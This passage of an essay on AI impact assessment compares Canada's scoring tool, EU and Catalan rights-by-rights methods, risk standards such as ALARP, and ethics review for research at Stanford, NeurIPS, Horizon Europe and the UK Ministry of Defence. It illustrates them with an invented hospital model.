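The earlier text, in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, required no special approval at the two lower levels. At level II and above, the proposed wording also requires departments to explain their reasons to anyone refused a benefit or service.

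The single threshold for mitigation can have a large effect. A system with a raw score of 90, or 53 per cent of the maximum, stays at level III if it has 61 mitigation points, just under 80 per cent. With one more point, it gets the deduction and its score falls to 76.5, or 45 per cent, which puts it at level II and removes the requirement that a human make the final decision. Officials complete the assessment at the start of the design phase and again before launch, so they have time to add safeguards that earn the extra point. This incentive is useful if the safeguards work, but officials get the point for having a safeguard even if they haven't shown that it reduces harm.

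Because the deduction is limited to 15 per cent, a department cannot escape a very high rating by describing its mitigation measures. The deduction can move a system from level IV to level III only if its raw score is below about 90 per cent. Many systems get no deduction. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps manage benefit claims, completed under an older version of the tool, show a raw score of 30, a mitigation score of 29 and a final score of 30. This put the system at level I, so it needed no expert review.

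Another problem is that, under the weights, harmless answers about data and project management can offset serious effects on people. Questions about impact account for 31 per cent of the points, slightly fewer than questions about data. No real system would score the maximum for impact and nothing elsewhere, but one that did would be at level II. Officials are also instructed to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because an unknown safeguard earns no credit, but incautious for risk questions, because a team that has not looked into a danger gets the same score as one that has looked and found none.

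Still, unlike most matrices, the Canadian system makes its questions and scoring rules public, requires departments to publish the results, and attaches definite consequences to each level. A member of the public who disagrees with a rating can find the answer that produced it.

### Rating each right separately

In May 2026, a research ethics team at the European Commission issued a note with a different method, intended mainly for applicants for EU research grants. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, reports that it has no numerical scores. Assessors identify the fundamental rights that a system could affect, such as privacy, equal treatment or health care. They then rate the risk to each right as low, medium, high or very high. The rating depends on four factors:

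- how likely the harm is
- how many people it could reach
- how serious it would be
- how difficult it would be to repair

Assessors do not average the ratings across rights, so a low risk to privacy cannot cancel out a high risk of discrimination. The note, by Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor in Turin, is expert advice and "does not constitute official EU guidance". *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) earlier set out the key elements of a template for such assessments.

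Experience with DPIAs is one reason to rate each right separately. According to the note, assessors in practice describe everything in the categories of data protection law, which obscures the reasons for their conclusions about other rights. Separate ratings make it harder to substitute a good answer about data storage for an answer about discrimination.

In October 2026, the Catalan Data Protection Authority (APDCAT) released software that applies a closely related method (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*). The user describes the system, selects the rights it could affect and gives each right four ratings. After the user enters mitigations, the program recalculates the residual risk. It runs on the user's own computer and exports a report. APDCAT warns that the results depend on what the organisation enters.

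Because Mantelero also led the group that developed the Catalan method, the similarity between the two is not independent evidence that the approach works. The group did test the method on four real cases, and Mantelero's university said these showed that assessors could do without long checklists. In practice, the method differs from Canada's tool mainly in how it counts mitigation. A Canadian department gets one deduction for the whole system, while a user of the Catalan program must state how each mitigation changes the risk to a particular right. This makes irrelevant safeguards easier to spot. For example, strong encryption might reduce the risk to privacy, but a user could not plausibly list it as a remedy for discrimination.

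Leaving out numbers solves only some of the matrix's problems. It prevents arithmetic that the ratings cannot support, and the unnoticed trade-offs between rights that result from it. But someone still has to decide whether, for example, an unlikely but irreparable harm to a few people is a medium or a high risk. Words such as "high" are also ordinal, and two assessors may use them differently.

### An invented hospital model, rated twice

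An invented example shows the difference. A hospital that admits 20,000 patients a year wants to use a model that flags patients likely to deteriorate within a day. The model reads vital signs, test results and nurses' notes, and a critical-care nurse visits everyone it flags. When the hospital tested it on a year of past records, the model missed 110 of the 1,000 patients who deteriorated, or 11 per cent.

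About 1,000 of the hospital's patients each year speak little of the local language. Nurses' notes on them are shorter because the patients find it harder to describe their symptoms. Fifty of these patients deteriorated, and the model missed 15 of them, or 30 per cent. Among the hospital's other patients, 950 deteriorated and the model missed 95, or 10 per cent.

The assessors first score each risk using a matrix that multiplies its ratings. The hospital requires a redesign if the score is 15 or more and permits a launch with monitoring if it is from 5 to 14.

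| Hazard | Likelihood (1–5) | Severity (1–5) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needless alarms wake patients and interrupt staff | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| The model misses patients who speak little of the local language | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Staff outside the care team see a patient's flag | 3 | 2 | 6 |

The assessors give the missed patients a likelihood of 2 because 15 cases among 20,000 admissions is fewer than one in a thousand. No hazard scores 15 or higher, so the hospital can launch the model. The scores also give managers no reason to deal with the missed patients before the needless alarms.

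Next, the assessors rate each right separately.

| Right | Likelihood | People exposed | Severity | Difficulty of repair | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health care (needless alarms) | Very high | High | Low | Low | Medium |
| Non-discrimination (missed patients) | High | Medium | Very high | Very high | High |
| Privacy (visible flags) | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |

This time one right is at high risk, and the hospital has to reduce that risk before launch, whatever the other rows contain. Converting the ratings to numbers from 1 to 4 and averaging them would have given 2.3, roughly "medium", and hidden the problem again.

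Much of the difference comes from which patients the assessors compared. In the matrix, they compared 15 missed patients with everyone the hospital admits. When they considered discrimination, they had to compare patients who speak little of the local language with other patients, and it was obvious that the first group's miss rate was three times as high. A careful team could have made the same comparison before filling in the matrix, or adopted a rule that any hazard with severity 5 needs action, whatever its score. Without such precautions, a bad decision based on the matrix can look properly calculated.

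Managers also cannot tell from separate ratings which of two high risks to tackle first, or what to do when reducing one risk increases another. For example, to check whether the model keeps missing the same patients, the hospital would have to record the language each patient speaks, which is a small loss of privacy. Someone has to decide whether the check is worth that loss and explain why.

### As low as possible, or as low as is reasonable?

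After rating the hazards, the hospital must decide how much residual risk to accept. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act would have required developers of high-risk systems to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, argue that this standard is unworkable because it doesn't let developers consider cost, and they could always take one more precaution.

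They support the argument with the history of medical devices, where European law used the same phrase. The international standard for device safety had allowed manufacturers to weigh costs, though with a strong bias towards reducing risk. In 2010 the Commission objected, and the standards body then clarified that manufacturers in Europe could not take economic considerations into account. The organisations that certify devices reported that nobody now knew when to stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised manufacturers to keep considering costs, but in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino conclude that a rule encourages companies to hide their real reasons when it is impossible to follow literally. Their evidence shows that the strict rule caused confusion and some concealment, but not whether devices became more or less safe.

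The main alternative is to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), one of the two tests in BS 8611 and long a part of British safety law. Novelli, Casolari and colleagues describe three ranges of risk in *How to evaluate the risks of Artificial Intelligence*. Some risks are intolerable except in extraordinary circumstances, and others are so small that ordinary good practice is enough. For risks in between, an organisation must keep reducing them until the next step would require a sacrifice "grossly disproportionate" to the improvement. It must therefore take a precaution even if the sacrifice slightly outweighs the benefit.

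The hospital's figures show how the two standards differ. Suppose nurses could use a telephone interpreter to check on the 1,000 patients who speak little of the local language. This would cost €150,000 a year and find 10 of the 15 patients the model misses. Few people would call that cost, €15,000 for each patient found in time, grossly disproportionate. The group's miss rate would fall from 30 to 10 per cent, the same as for everyone else. Both standards would require the hospital to make these checks.

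The hospital would still miss 100 patients a year in total. Suppose it could find another 20 by having a critical-care nurse examine every patient every hour, at a cost of €20 million a year. That is €1 million for each additional patient found, and the hospital could almost certainly help more people by spending the money elsewhere. ALARP is clearly the better standard here. It lets the hospital keep using the model without hiring the nurses. A literal reading of "as far as possible" would require the hospital to pay for the nurses or give up the model, and without the model it would miss more patients.

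The final AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains parts of both approaches. Developers of high-risk systems must reduce risks "as far as technically feasible" through design, and the residual risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The European Parliament had wanted "reasonably judged to be acceptable", but the final text leaves out "reasonably". However, the duty covers only risks that developers can reasonably reduce through design or by giving users adequate information. The Act sets no figure for an acceptable amount of discrimination or loss of privacy, so developers, standards bodies and regulators will have to decide together what is acceptable.

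Fraser and Bello y Villarino argue that deciding how much risk is acceptable is a question of values, and that regulators and affected people should have a say in it alongside companies. This outside involvement matters more under a reasonableness test than under a strict one, because developers could otherwise interpret "reasonable" to suit their own budgets.

### Wrongs that benefits may not excuse

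So far, the hospital could close the gap between its patients cheaply. Suppose instead that the interpreters cost €10 million a year. That is €1 million for each patient found, the same price that made hourly examinations look excessive. An assessor who applied ALARP mechanically would let the hospital launch the model without closing the gap.

Many people would object that the two cases differ even though the price is the same. The 100 patients missed in the earlier case could be anyone, whereas the 15 missed here come from a group that already finds it harder to get good care. The hospital would be giving them worse service so that others could have better service cheaply. On this view, the hospital owes each patient equal treatment, and benefiting other patients does not make up for failing to provide it. The Commission note's ban on averaging reflects part of this idea, because it stops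 a benefit to one right from concealing damage to another. The ban does not settle whether the hospital may knowingly accept that damage.

Novelli and colleagues think some weighing is unavoidable. They propose a proportionality test, adapted from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy, that compares a system's effects on rights with the effects of restricting it. Restrictions affect rights too. Abandoning the model would make the groups more equal, but it would not identify any more patients. The hospital would also lose the chance to help the 890 deteriorating patients the model would have flagged, including 35 who speak little of the local language.

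That reply is strong only if the model leaves nobody worse off. Nurses who come to trust the flags may spend less time with patients who aren't flagged. The 15 missed patients could then get less attention than they would have without the model, and the hospital would be exposing them to danger for other people's benefit. A trial on the wards could show whether this happens, so the moral argument depends partly on evidence that the matrix did not require.

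Some uses are wrong regardless of such evidence. If the hospital told the model to ignore patients who need interpreters because treating them costs more, it would be using their language as a reason to let them come to harm. The savings would not count in favour of doing so. The AI Act treats a few uses this way. For example, it bans certain kinds of social scoring outright instead of asking developers to reduce the risk. The list is short, though, and not every ban is absolute. The Act generally bars police from using live facial recognition in public places but permits it for narrow purposes such as preventing a terrorist attack.

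It seems best to apply the two ideas in order. Assessors should first ask whether the system would wrong somebody in a way no benefit could justify, and reject it if so. They can then weigh the remaining risks by a standard of reasonableness, as long as they identify who bears each risk and who gains from it. If interpreters cost €10 million, the hospital might still launch the model. It would then owe an explanation to the patients it expects the model to miss, along with a cheaper form of protection, such as routine checks by ward staff, and a commitment to withdraw the model if those patients turn out worse off.

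## What should be assessed in basic research?

The hospital in the last example could count the patients its model missed because it had a year of records and a definite use in mind. Basic researchers usually have neither. A team proving a theorem about neural networks cannot list the people its work will affect or say how often it will harm them. The team therefore has very little information for most of the eight steps of an assessment, and researchers disagree about whether to attempt one at all.

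### Reasons to start early

In the first months of a project, researchers choose their data, what a model should predict and how to measure success. These choices become harder to reverse as other work comes to depend on them. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*, therefore argue that ethical reflection belongs at the start of a project. One researcher they interviewed thought that reviewers' comments on data collection could have changed the project, but the team had already collected the data.

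Early research choices also carry over into later products. For *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers in Assessing, Articulating, and Addressing the Potential Negative*, Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan (2024) interviewed a company researcher whose AI models helped generate alt text, the image descriptions that blind people's software reads aloud. By the time the researcher published a paper on their limitations, a product team had already built the models into new features to meet a quarterly goal.

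An early assessment may also be the only one. Research ethics committees usually disregard the long-range effects of a study's findings, and the EU AI Act largely exempts systems built solely for research.

### Objections and replies

Nobody can list the uses of a general result in advance. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, acknowledged this in 2020 when it required authors to discuss the societal impact of their papers but let those with very theoretical work answer "not applicable". Assessors who try to list them anyway may produce a long list of imagined harms that hides the few worth worrying about.

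Assessors can examine research materials without predicting how they will be used. For example, they can check whether a set of photographs contains few dark-skinned faces. Some general research also has fairly predictable consequences. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) report in *AI Ethics Statements* that OpenAI's paper presenting its language model GPT-3 had the longest impact statement at the 2020 NeurIPS conference. The 4,337-word statement covered misuse, fairness and energy use, which all became familiar public concerns once such models were widely used.

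A second complaint is that a rule for all research mostly burdens work that will never hurt anybody. Stanford University's experience partly supports this. Bernstein and colleagues, who set up a review panel there, estimate that having junior staff sort proposals first could halve the number the panel's professors have to read, since many carry no substantial risk. This suggests keeping the first review short and sending the panel only the proposals that may carry substantial risk. The first review has to be accurate, however, because a risky project it misses will get no further attention.

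Ethics assessment can also become a ritual. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019), in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, warn that for some researchers ethics approval has become a "tick box" exercise, a hurdle to clear before the real work. They propose adding a review after the research to the one before it. Another solution is to have someone read the researchers' answers who can withhold something the researchers need until the answers are adequate. The experiences of Stanford and NeurIPS, described below, suggest that this matters more than the wording of the questions.

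Some researchers also fear for academic freedom. An engineer at Stanford argued that ethical concerns about where a line of research might lead can make it more important to study. This is a serious point for basic research, since people cannot guard against a danger that nobody is allowed to investigate. Bernstein and colleagues reply that researchers who dislike the review can seek funding elsewhere. That reply gets weaker as more funders adopt similar reviews, and they accept that they would then have to reconsider. A better safeguard is for the panel to negotiate precautions but leave the choice of topic to researchers, as Stanford's panel mostly does.

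### How Stanford's review works

Stanford began its Ethics and Society Review (ESR) in 2020, in partnership with the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which awards research grants. The process has five steps:

1. **Statement.** Researchers attach a statement, often about a page long, to their grant application. They describe the risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They then set out principles that anyone in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and explain how their own design applies them.
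2. **Scientific review.** The institute judges the applications on merit as usual and forwards only those it wants to fund.
3. **Panel review.** At least two professors read each proposal, one who knows the field and one from a different discipline. Each writes comments and gives a score for concern from 1 to 5, which the researchers do not see. The panel then meets to discuss the most worrying or difficult proposals.
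4. **Response.** All the researchers receive the comments. The panel clears the proposals that cause little concern and asks the other teams to reply. The chairs continue the exchange, by email or in a meeting, until the team has a reasonable plan for reducing the risks.
5. **Release of funds.** The panel sends the institute its recommendation. Researchers get no money until the process is complete, but the institute makes the final decision, so the panel can only recommend a refusal.

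The requirement to propose precautions was added because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely, which gave the panel nothing to improve.

In one case, six professors wanted to build AI tutors and test them online and in schools. The panel asked whether schools would use the tutors to replace teachers, and whose data the team would collect. It also warned that a system rewarded for keeping students engaged might focus on those who were easiest to keep engaged and neglect those most likely to drop out. The hospital program had the same type of fault, since it used a convenient measure in place of the real aim. The team promised to design the tutors for classrooms with a teacher present, test them with diverse groups of students and consult experts on educational equity throughout the project.

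A project on detecting stress at work had a less convincing outcome. The panel worried that employers or governments could use the technology for surveillance. The researchers eventually promised that every paper they published would explain the technology's privacy protections and why they mattered, which the panel accepted as appropriate to the level of risk. But an employer who later buys a product based on the research does not have to read the papers or adopt the protections.

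### What the first year showed

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small seed grants. It asked the applicants for all six large grants and ten of the seed grants to respond to its comments, and it eventually supported all 41 proposals.

Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the researchers with seed grants. Of the 26 who answered, 15 (58 per cent) agreed that the review had influenced the design of their project, although five chose only "somewhat agree". All 26 were willing to go through it again, about eight of them only if they had to. This surprised Bernstein, who had expected complaints about red tape, according to Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*.

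With so few answers, the margin of error is wide. The published version of the study, Bernstein, Levi and colleagues' *Ethics and Society Review* (2021), gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 37 to 77 per cent for the share whose design the review influenced, and 87 to 100 per cent for the share willing to return.

The answers are also the researchers' own opinions. The study had no comparison group of similar projects that skipped the review, and nobody had measured the researchers' habits beforehand. Twelve of the 35 projects did not reply to the survey, and a few researchers said they had applied to this programme because it included an ethics review. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They were also evaluating their own scheme, although they had outsiders conduct the interviews.

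The interviews suggest a smaller effect than the survey does. Four of the 16 researchers could name something specific they had changed. One, who was studying well-being in buildings, was considering making privacy the main research question and buildings just one application. Six others said it was too early to point to a change but expected the review to shape their work.

The best evidence that the panel contributed something comes from the documents, because it does not depend on anyone's memory or gratitude. In 26 of the 35 seed projects, the panel raised at least one risk that the researchers had not mentioned. The researchers most often discussed whether their data and participants were representative (18 of 35), while the panel most often added possible harm to particular groups (11 of 35). These counts show that outsiders notice different risks, but not that the additional risks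 were real or that the precautions worked.

By November 2024 the panel had reviewed over 160 proposals, worth more than $67 million in research funds (Stanford HAI, 2024). Bias came up in 80 per cent of the institute's projects, deliberate misuse in 61 per cent, worsening inequality in 60 per cent and privacy in 45 per cent. These figures count the risks that researchers or panel members raised, so they partly reflect what people at Stanford have learned to look for.

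The researchers had asked for more guidance in the first year, and the form now includes questions and examples. One team was developing an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, and the examples helped them see that somebody could use it to design poisons. They offered to publish the intended uses and monitor how people used the tool, but the panel wanted stronger measures. The team consulted policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and voluntarily went back to the panel for more advice. The panel has since developed a framework for dealing with misuse of AI in biomedicine.

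Almost all the projects Stanford has described had an intended use, such as teaching, diagnosing cancer or measuring stress. The results are therefore better evidence about early applied research than about research that proves theorems.

### Impact statements at NeurIPS

In 2020, NeurIPS required every author to include a section on the paper's positive and negative broader impacts. The section did not count towards the page limit, and *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) notes that the official guidance was limited.

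Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The average length was 169 words, about seven sentences, and the shortest read "Not applicable". Authors opted out in this way for about 10 per cent of papers, including 25 per cent of theory papers and 2 per cent of applications papers. That difference is roughly what one would hope for if authors were judging relevance sensibly, though three quarters of theory papers still included a statement when their authors could have opted out.

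Authors tended to emphasise positive impacts. An average statement contained 4.6 words related to "positive" and 3.6 related to "negative". Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude measure, since a sentence about medical uses can be optimistic without containing any such word. In a survey by Abuhamad and Rheault, *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (2020), the great majority of authors reported spending less than two hours on their statement, and almost half reported spending less than one.

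Authors had little reason to do more, because there was no standard of quality and, as *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) explains, the conference did not reject papers on the basis of the statement alone. A separate check, in which reviewers could flag a paper for ethical concerns, had more effect. If a flagged paper had strong technical reviews, the organisers passed it to ethics advisers. They did this for 13 of more than 9,000 submissions. The conference rejected four of these and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact section or removed problematic data sets. Thirteen papers are too few to support a general conclusion.

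The timing was poor in any case, because an author who finds a problem while writing up the results can describe it, and perhaps withhold some data, but cannot easily change the research design.

In 2021 the organisers dropped the compulsory section, saying that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. They replaced it with a checklist on responsible research that included a question about whether authors had discussed any potential negative societal impacts. Any discussion now counted towards the page limit, although the organisers allowed an extra page for this and other new requirements. Ashurst and colleagues note that the change made it harder to study what authors wrote, because the discussion could appear anywhere in a paper. They add that one year was too short a trial to show what impact statements could achieve with better guidance.

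### Researchers inside companies

In the summer of 2023, Deng and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers with experience at 12 technology companies, in fields from hardware security to sociology. Sixteen of them said they began thinking about a paper's impact statement only when the deadline was near.

Many researchers in the study by Deng and colleagues believed their work affected society only through products, so product teams should deal with any harm. Some could not find out whether a product team was using their work, in one case because of non-disclosure agreements between teams. Others said product teams ignored their advice or did not read their papers. If these accounts are typical, each group can assume the other is dealing with the harm. However, Deng and colleagues heard mainly from the research side, and product teams might describe the arrangement differently.

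Company culture also discouraged questions. One junior researcher working on software that swaps faces in images worried about misuse, especially by users under 18, but said nothing because they didn't want to spoil their manager's excitement. Another researcher said that layoffs of AI ethics researchers had made colleagues reluctant to tell their managers about possible harms. Researchers are unlikely to report such worries on a form that goes only to their own manager.

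Of the 25 researchers, 23 confused the effects of their research on society with research integrity or the protection of study participants, including some who specialised in responsible AI. When asked how the team had assessed possible harm to society, one researcher described protecting participants' privacy. Bernstein and colleagues found the same confusion at Stanford, where 14 of the 35 statements raised issues that the ordinary research ethics committee handles. A form for basic research should therefore list at the top the harms it does not cover.

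Such misunderstandings are often easy to correct. A computational biologist and a virtual-reality researcher at a finance company both thought an assessment was unnecessary because the authorities or their colleagues would stop anyone with bad intentions. When they worked through a draft assessment form with Deng and colleagues, both thought of ways somebody might accidentally misuse their research and agreed that these were worth writing down. The sample is small, and the interviewers recruited some participants through personal contacts, so the study is better evidence of how assessment fails in companies than of how often it fails.

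### Horizon Europe

Horizon Europe, the European Union's main research funding programme, applies ethics review to every field it supports. All applicants fill in an ethics self-assessment, which now has a separate category for AI alongside older ones such as animal experiments and personal data. The EU's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021) includes projects that merely use an AI system in this category, because a new use can raise ethical issues that the original use did not.

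After the scientific evaluation, ethics experts screen proposals in line for funding. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020 grant proposals* describes how two or more outside experts did this under the previous programme. Proposals with serious or complex issues get a fuller assessment before the researchers receive a grant, and the funders can check some projects again while they run. As at Stanford, the review comes when researchers have a strong reason to cooperate.

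The European Commission published voluntary guidance for AI projects, *Ethics By Design and Ethics of Use Approaches for Artificial Intelligence* (Dainow and Brey, 2021). The guidance divides development into six phases: setting objectives, specifying requirements, high-level design, collecting data, detailed design and testing. In each phase, developers check their work against six principles, including fairness, privacy and human oversight. A project whose aim is fundamentally incompatible with the principles should not go ahead. Researchers should assume any data they gather is biased or incomplete until they have shown otherwise.

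Dainow and Brey apply proportionality throughout, so the depth of a project's ethical risk evaluation should depend on whether the research is basic, precompetitive or somewhere in between. They also want the evaluation to cover how to assess and reduce risks after deployment. This is sensible for a prototype that may soon have users, but a researcher proving a theorem would have to invent a deployment and precautions for it. Dainow and Brey do not say which tasks a basic project can skip, although the high-level design phase alone has 21 guidelines. Applicants and reviewers have to agree on what to skip, and a cautious applicant will probably fill in everything.

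According to Mantelero, EU ethics review has traditionally not focused specifically on fundamental rights. Mantelero's note *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (May 2026) provides separate questionnaires for researchers and reviewers, along with examples and a worked case. Assessors rate the risk to each right separately. One example is a companion robot for schoolchildren, which might express values of its own. Assessors are directed to consider freedom of thought, the rights of the child and cultural diversity, as well as data protection issues such as what the robot records.

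The note's ratings depend on facts that basic research cannot provide, such as how many people a harm could affect. Researchers can still use a list of rights to help them think of possible harms, as long as they don't have to rate each one.

### A minimal assessment

A reasonable minimum for basic research is for the researchers to write a one-page assessment before they collect data and have somebody outside the project read it. The assessment needs to answer five questions. The table shows the answers for the neural-network theorem and the algorithm that predicts toxicity.

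| Question | Theorem about neural networks | Algorithm that predicts toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Would the aim itself, or the work needed to reach it, wrong anybody? | No | No |
| What will other people reuse, and what are its known faults? | A proof and its assumptions | Data, code and a trained model, which may be unreliable for unfamiliar chemicals |
| Could somebody cause serious harm with the results and little further work? | No | Yes, by searching for poisons |
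| What would make this assessment out of date? | Somebody relies on the theorem to justify a particular system | A public release, a new group of users or a large gain in accuracy |
| Who will watch for that? | The lead researcher, before each publication | A named person outside the team |

The theorem needs no further assessment for now. The toxicity algorithm should go to a panel before it is funded, because of the answer to the third question. Work that others will reuse should also get a fuller review if it has serious faults, even if no one can yet name a user. For example, a team planning to release a large collection of recorded speech should find out which accents are missing while it can still record more speakers.

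The page leaves out likelihood and severity scores, a judgement of residual risk and a full list of affected people. In basic research these would be guesses, and later readers could mistake a guess in a risk table for a finding. The page can also leave out predictions about distant social effects, unless the researchers have a specific reason to expect such effects.

The outside reader is the most valuable part of the assessment. In about three quarters of the seed projects at Stanford, the interdisciplinary panel raised risks that the researchers had missed. NeurIPS authors, who mostly had no outside reader, wrote one paragraph each. One reader with half an hour can't match a panel, but can notice when a team has written only about its volunteers' privacy.

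The researchers should review the page before they publish a paper or release data, code or a model. They should also send it to anyone who wants to build on the work, including product teams in their own company. Suppose a firm later cites the theorem as a reason to test a medical model on fewer patients. The mathematicians could not have been expected to foresee that, but the firm would learn from their page which assumptions the proof depends on, and that relying on the theorem for a particular system requires a new assessment.

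## How should the assessment grow as work moves towards use?

A one-page assessment is enough for a theorem that nobody is using, but not for a model that decides which patients a nurse visits. Prototypes, laboratory trials and pilot projects fall between the two, and an organisation needs a rule for how much assessment each requires. It can ask teams to do more as the technology matures, or when the possible harm is more serious.

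The two rules often give the same result. A proof about neural networks is immature and harmless, and the care-programme software was mature and able to leave sick people without help. The rules give different results for a spelling checker that people have used for ten years, which is mature but can do little damage, and for the algorithm for predicting toxicity, which somebody could have used to search for poisons while it was still a research project.

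### Maturity and possible harm

The best reason for scaling the assessment by stage is that assessors know more later, so a long form for early research would mostly be filled with guesses. A project's stage is also fairly easy to establish, since people who disagree about how bad a harm would be can usually agree on whether a prototype has left the laboratory.

But a system's maturity is a poor guide to how dangerous it is, and a rule based on maturity gives teams a reason to keep calling their work "research". A benefits agency could run a fraud model on real claimants for three years, call it a pilot throughout, and never have to do a full assessment.

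Scaling the assessment to the stakes avoids that problem. For example, under a workshop proposal from the Australian Department of Defence, which is not official policy, contractors would write a detailed legal and ethical plan only if the ethical risk assessment put their programme above a certain threshold. But somebody has to estimate the stakes before deciding how thorough the assessment should be. That estimate is least reliable early in a project, and the people making it usually want the project to go ahead.

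An organisation can use both rules if they serve different purposes. The stage of the work is a good guide to what evidence a team ought to have, but the stakes are a better guide to who should check that evidence and whether the work may continue.

Defence ministries have a particular reason to combine the two, because they both fund early research and use the results. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) apply to everything from research to decommissioning. Britain's rules have a similar scope and set out in more detail who must do what.

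### How JSP 936 combines the two

Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936 is the UK Ministry of Defence's policy on AI. Its first part, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), contains the rules. Its second part is a toolkit for ethical risk assessment. This part is not available to the public, according to *JSP 936*, a page on a training site for people who develop AI for the ministry, but the site and the minutes of the ministry's ethics panel describe much of the toolkit's contents.

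The rules cover all ministry staff in every phase of a system's life, explicitly including people who provide research at any technology readiness level (TRL). Teams must apply five ethical principles whatever the TRL: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The amount of work should be proportionate to the maturity and nature of the application. The ministry uses "must" for duties and "should" for recommendations, so an early project cannot skip the principles but can deal with them briefly. The directive does not specify how briefly, or list the tasks a team at TRL 2 may leave out. The European Commission's guidance for research projects has the same gap.

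The directive also excludes some mature products because little is at stake. It does not cover public search engines or predictive text on phones, and it excludes ordinary office assistants only if the material they produce carries little risk.

Every team that develops or uses AI must assess its ethical risks at the outset. The UK Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2024) record how a specialist from the ministry's research laboratory, Dstl, presented a process with two stages:

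1. The team does a quick assessment (triage) of the benefits, the ethical risks and the possible mitigations. It has a short template, a sheet of questions for each principle and a library of earlier cases to help.
2. If the ethical risks score medium or higher, the team should consult relevant experts and stakeholders. If they score high or very high, the project also needs more senior approval, with support from ethics experts.

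The template has five questions, which the training site reproduces in *How can the MOD AI Principles help me assess and manage ethical risk?*. The team describes what it is trying to achieve, why it is using AI, whom the system might affect, where people are likely to use it, and how it might fail. The team also lists any alternatives it considered under the question about AI, and covers misuse and the likely effects of not using the system under the question about failure. Teams can leave some answers blank at first, because the gaps show them where they need advice. This suits early research well, when the answers are often still unknown.

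The team then gives each use of AI an overall rating that combines likelihood and impact. The rating determines who must approve the project.

| Ethical risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Under-Secretary, one of the ministry's top officials, or ministers in exceptional cases |
| Major | A body that oversees the whole of defence, such as the committee that approves investments |
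| Moderate or minor | The part of defence that runs the project, such as the Army, which can delegate the decision to its normal business processes |

A project can therefore reach ministers on ethical grounds even if its budget is too small to bring it to their attention. For any AI component with a major or higher risk, the team should also record why it chose AI over existing technology.

A weakness of the scheme is that the residual risk determines who approves the work, although few mitigations are in place at the outset. A team can therefore face less scrutiny because it is optimistic about its planned mitigations. Suppose the invented hospital from earlier used this scheme and planned to protect the patients its model tended to miss by providing telephone interpreters. A team that assumed the interpreters would work might rate the risk as moderate and get approval locally, while a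 more cautious team might rate it as major and have to ask somebody more senior.

Canada's cap on the deduction for mitigation limits this effect. JSP 936 has no such cap, though it singles out uses of physical force and novel or contentious uses for special attention. A simple remedy would be to choose the approver by inherent risk until somebody has tested the mitigations.

### Changes, handovers and halts

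Teams must repeat the assessment if a material change in the project's scope or outputs could alter its overall risk. *How often are ethical risk assessments required?*, also from the training site, gives examples of such changes, including an update that lets the system learn in new ways, use in a place where different laws apply, and a move from a non-operational to an operational setting. So progress from one stage to the next can itself prompt a reassessment.

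A system's maturity also depends on where it is used. When the UK Ministry of Defence buys a robot designed for civilian use, the team must identify how military conditions differ and test whether the robot performs worse in them. A delivery robot that works reliably on city pavements may be only a prototype where someone is trying to confuse its sensors.

The directive also covers handovers. Each part of defence has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who must make sure that AI projects have proper ethical oversight. When a system moves from development to operational use, the officer on the development side must check that the new owners have arrangements for accountability, and the officer on the receiving side must understand and accept the risk. These duties address the problem that Deng and colleagues found in technology companies, where researchers left product teams to deal with possible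 harms and those teams sometimes ignored the researchers' advice.

Models must also come with information about their assumptions, known errors and weaknesses. The ministry's handbook for AI practitioners provides templates for this. Whittaker's article for a law firm, *AI and Defence*, describes "model cards", short documents on a model's purpose, performance, risks and limitations that make the model easier to reuse. The handbook's section on law and ethics was still unfinished when Whittaker wrote the article.

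If the ethical risk becomes unacceptable, the team must safely halt the work until it can manage the risk. The directive gives three such situations: significant negative impacts are imminent, severe harms are already occurring, or there is a catastrophic risk. The rule applies to development as well as deployment, so a team must also halt work on a dangerous prototype.

The ministry, however, holds that compliance depends on how a system does something rather than what it does, and that developers can probably make most concepts acceptable by changing the design or adding human control. An assessor who starts from that position will be good at suggesting improvements but slow to conclude that a project should not exist.

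Urgent projects may handle and own risk differently. The training site warns that "Doing something stupid faster than your opponent is not a strategic advantage," and advises teams in a hurry to borrow from similar cases in the library.

### The first year of JSP 936

When the UK Ministry of Defence issued the directive in November 2024, it described the requirements as an ideal end state and told teams that could not yet meet them to plan how they would. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reports on progress about a year later. It summarises statements by senior officers in 17 organisations, from the Army to the Oil and Pipeline Agency.

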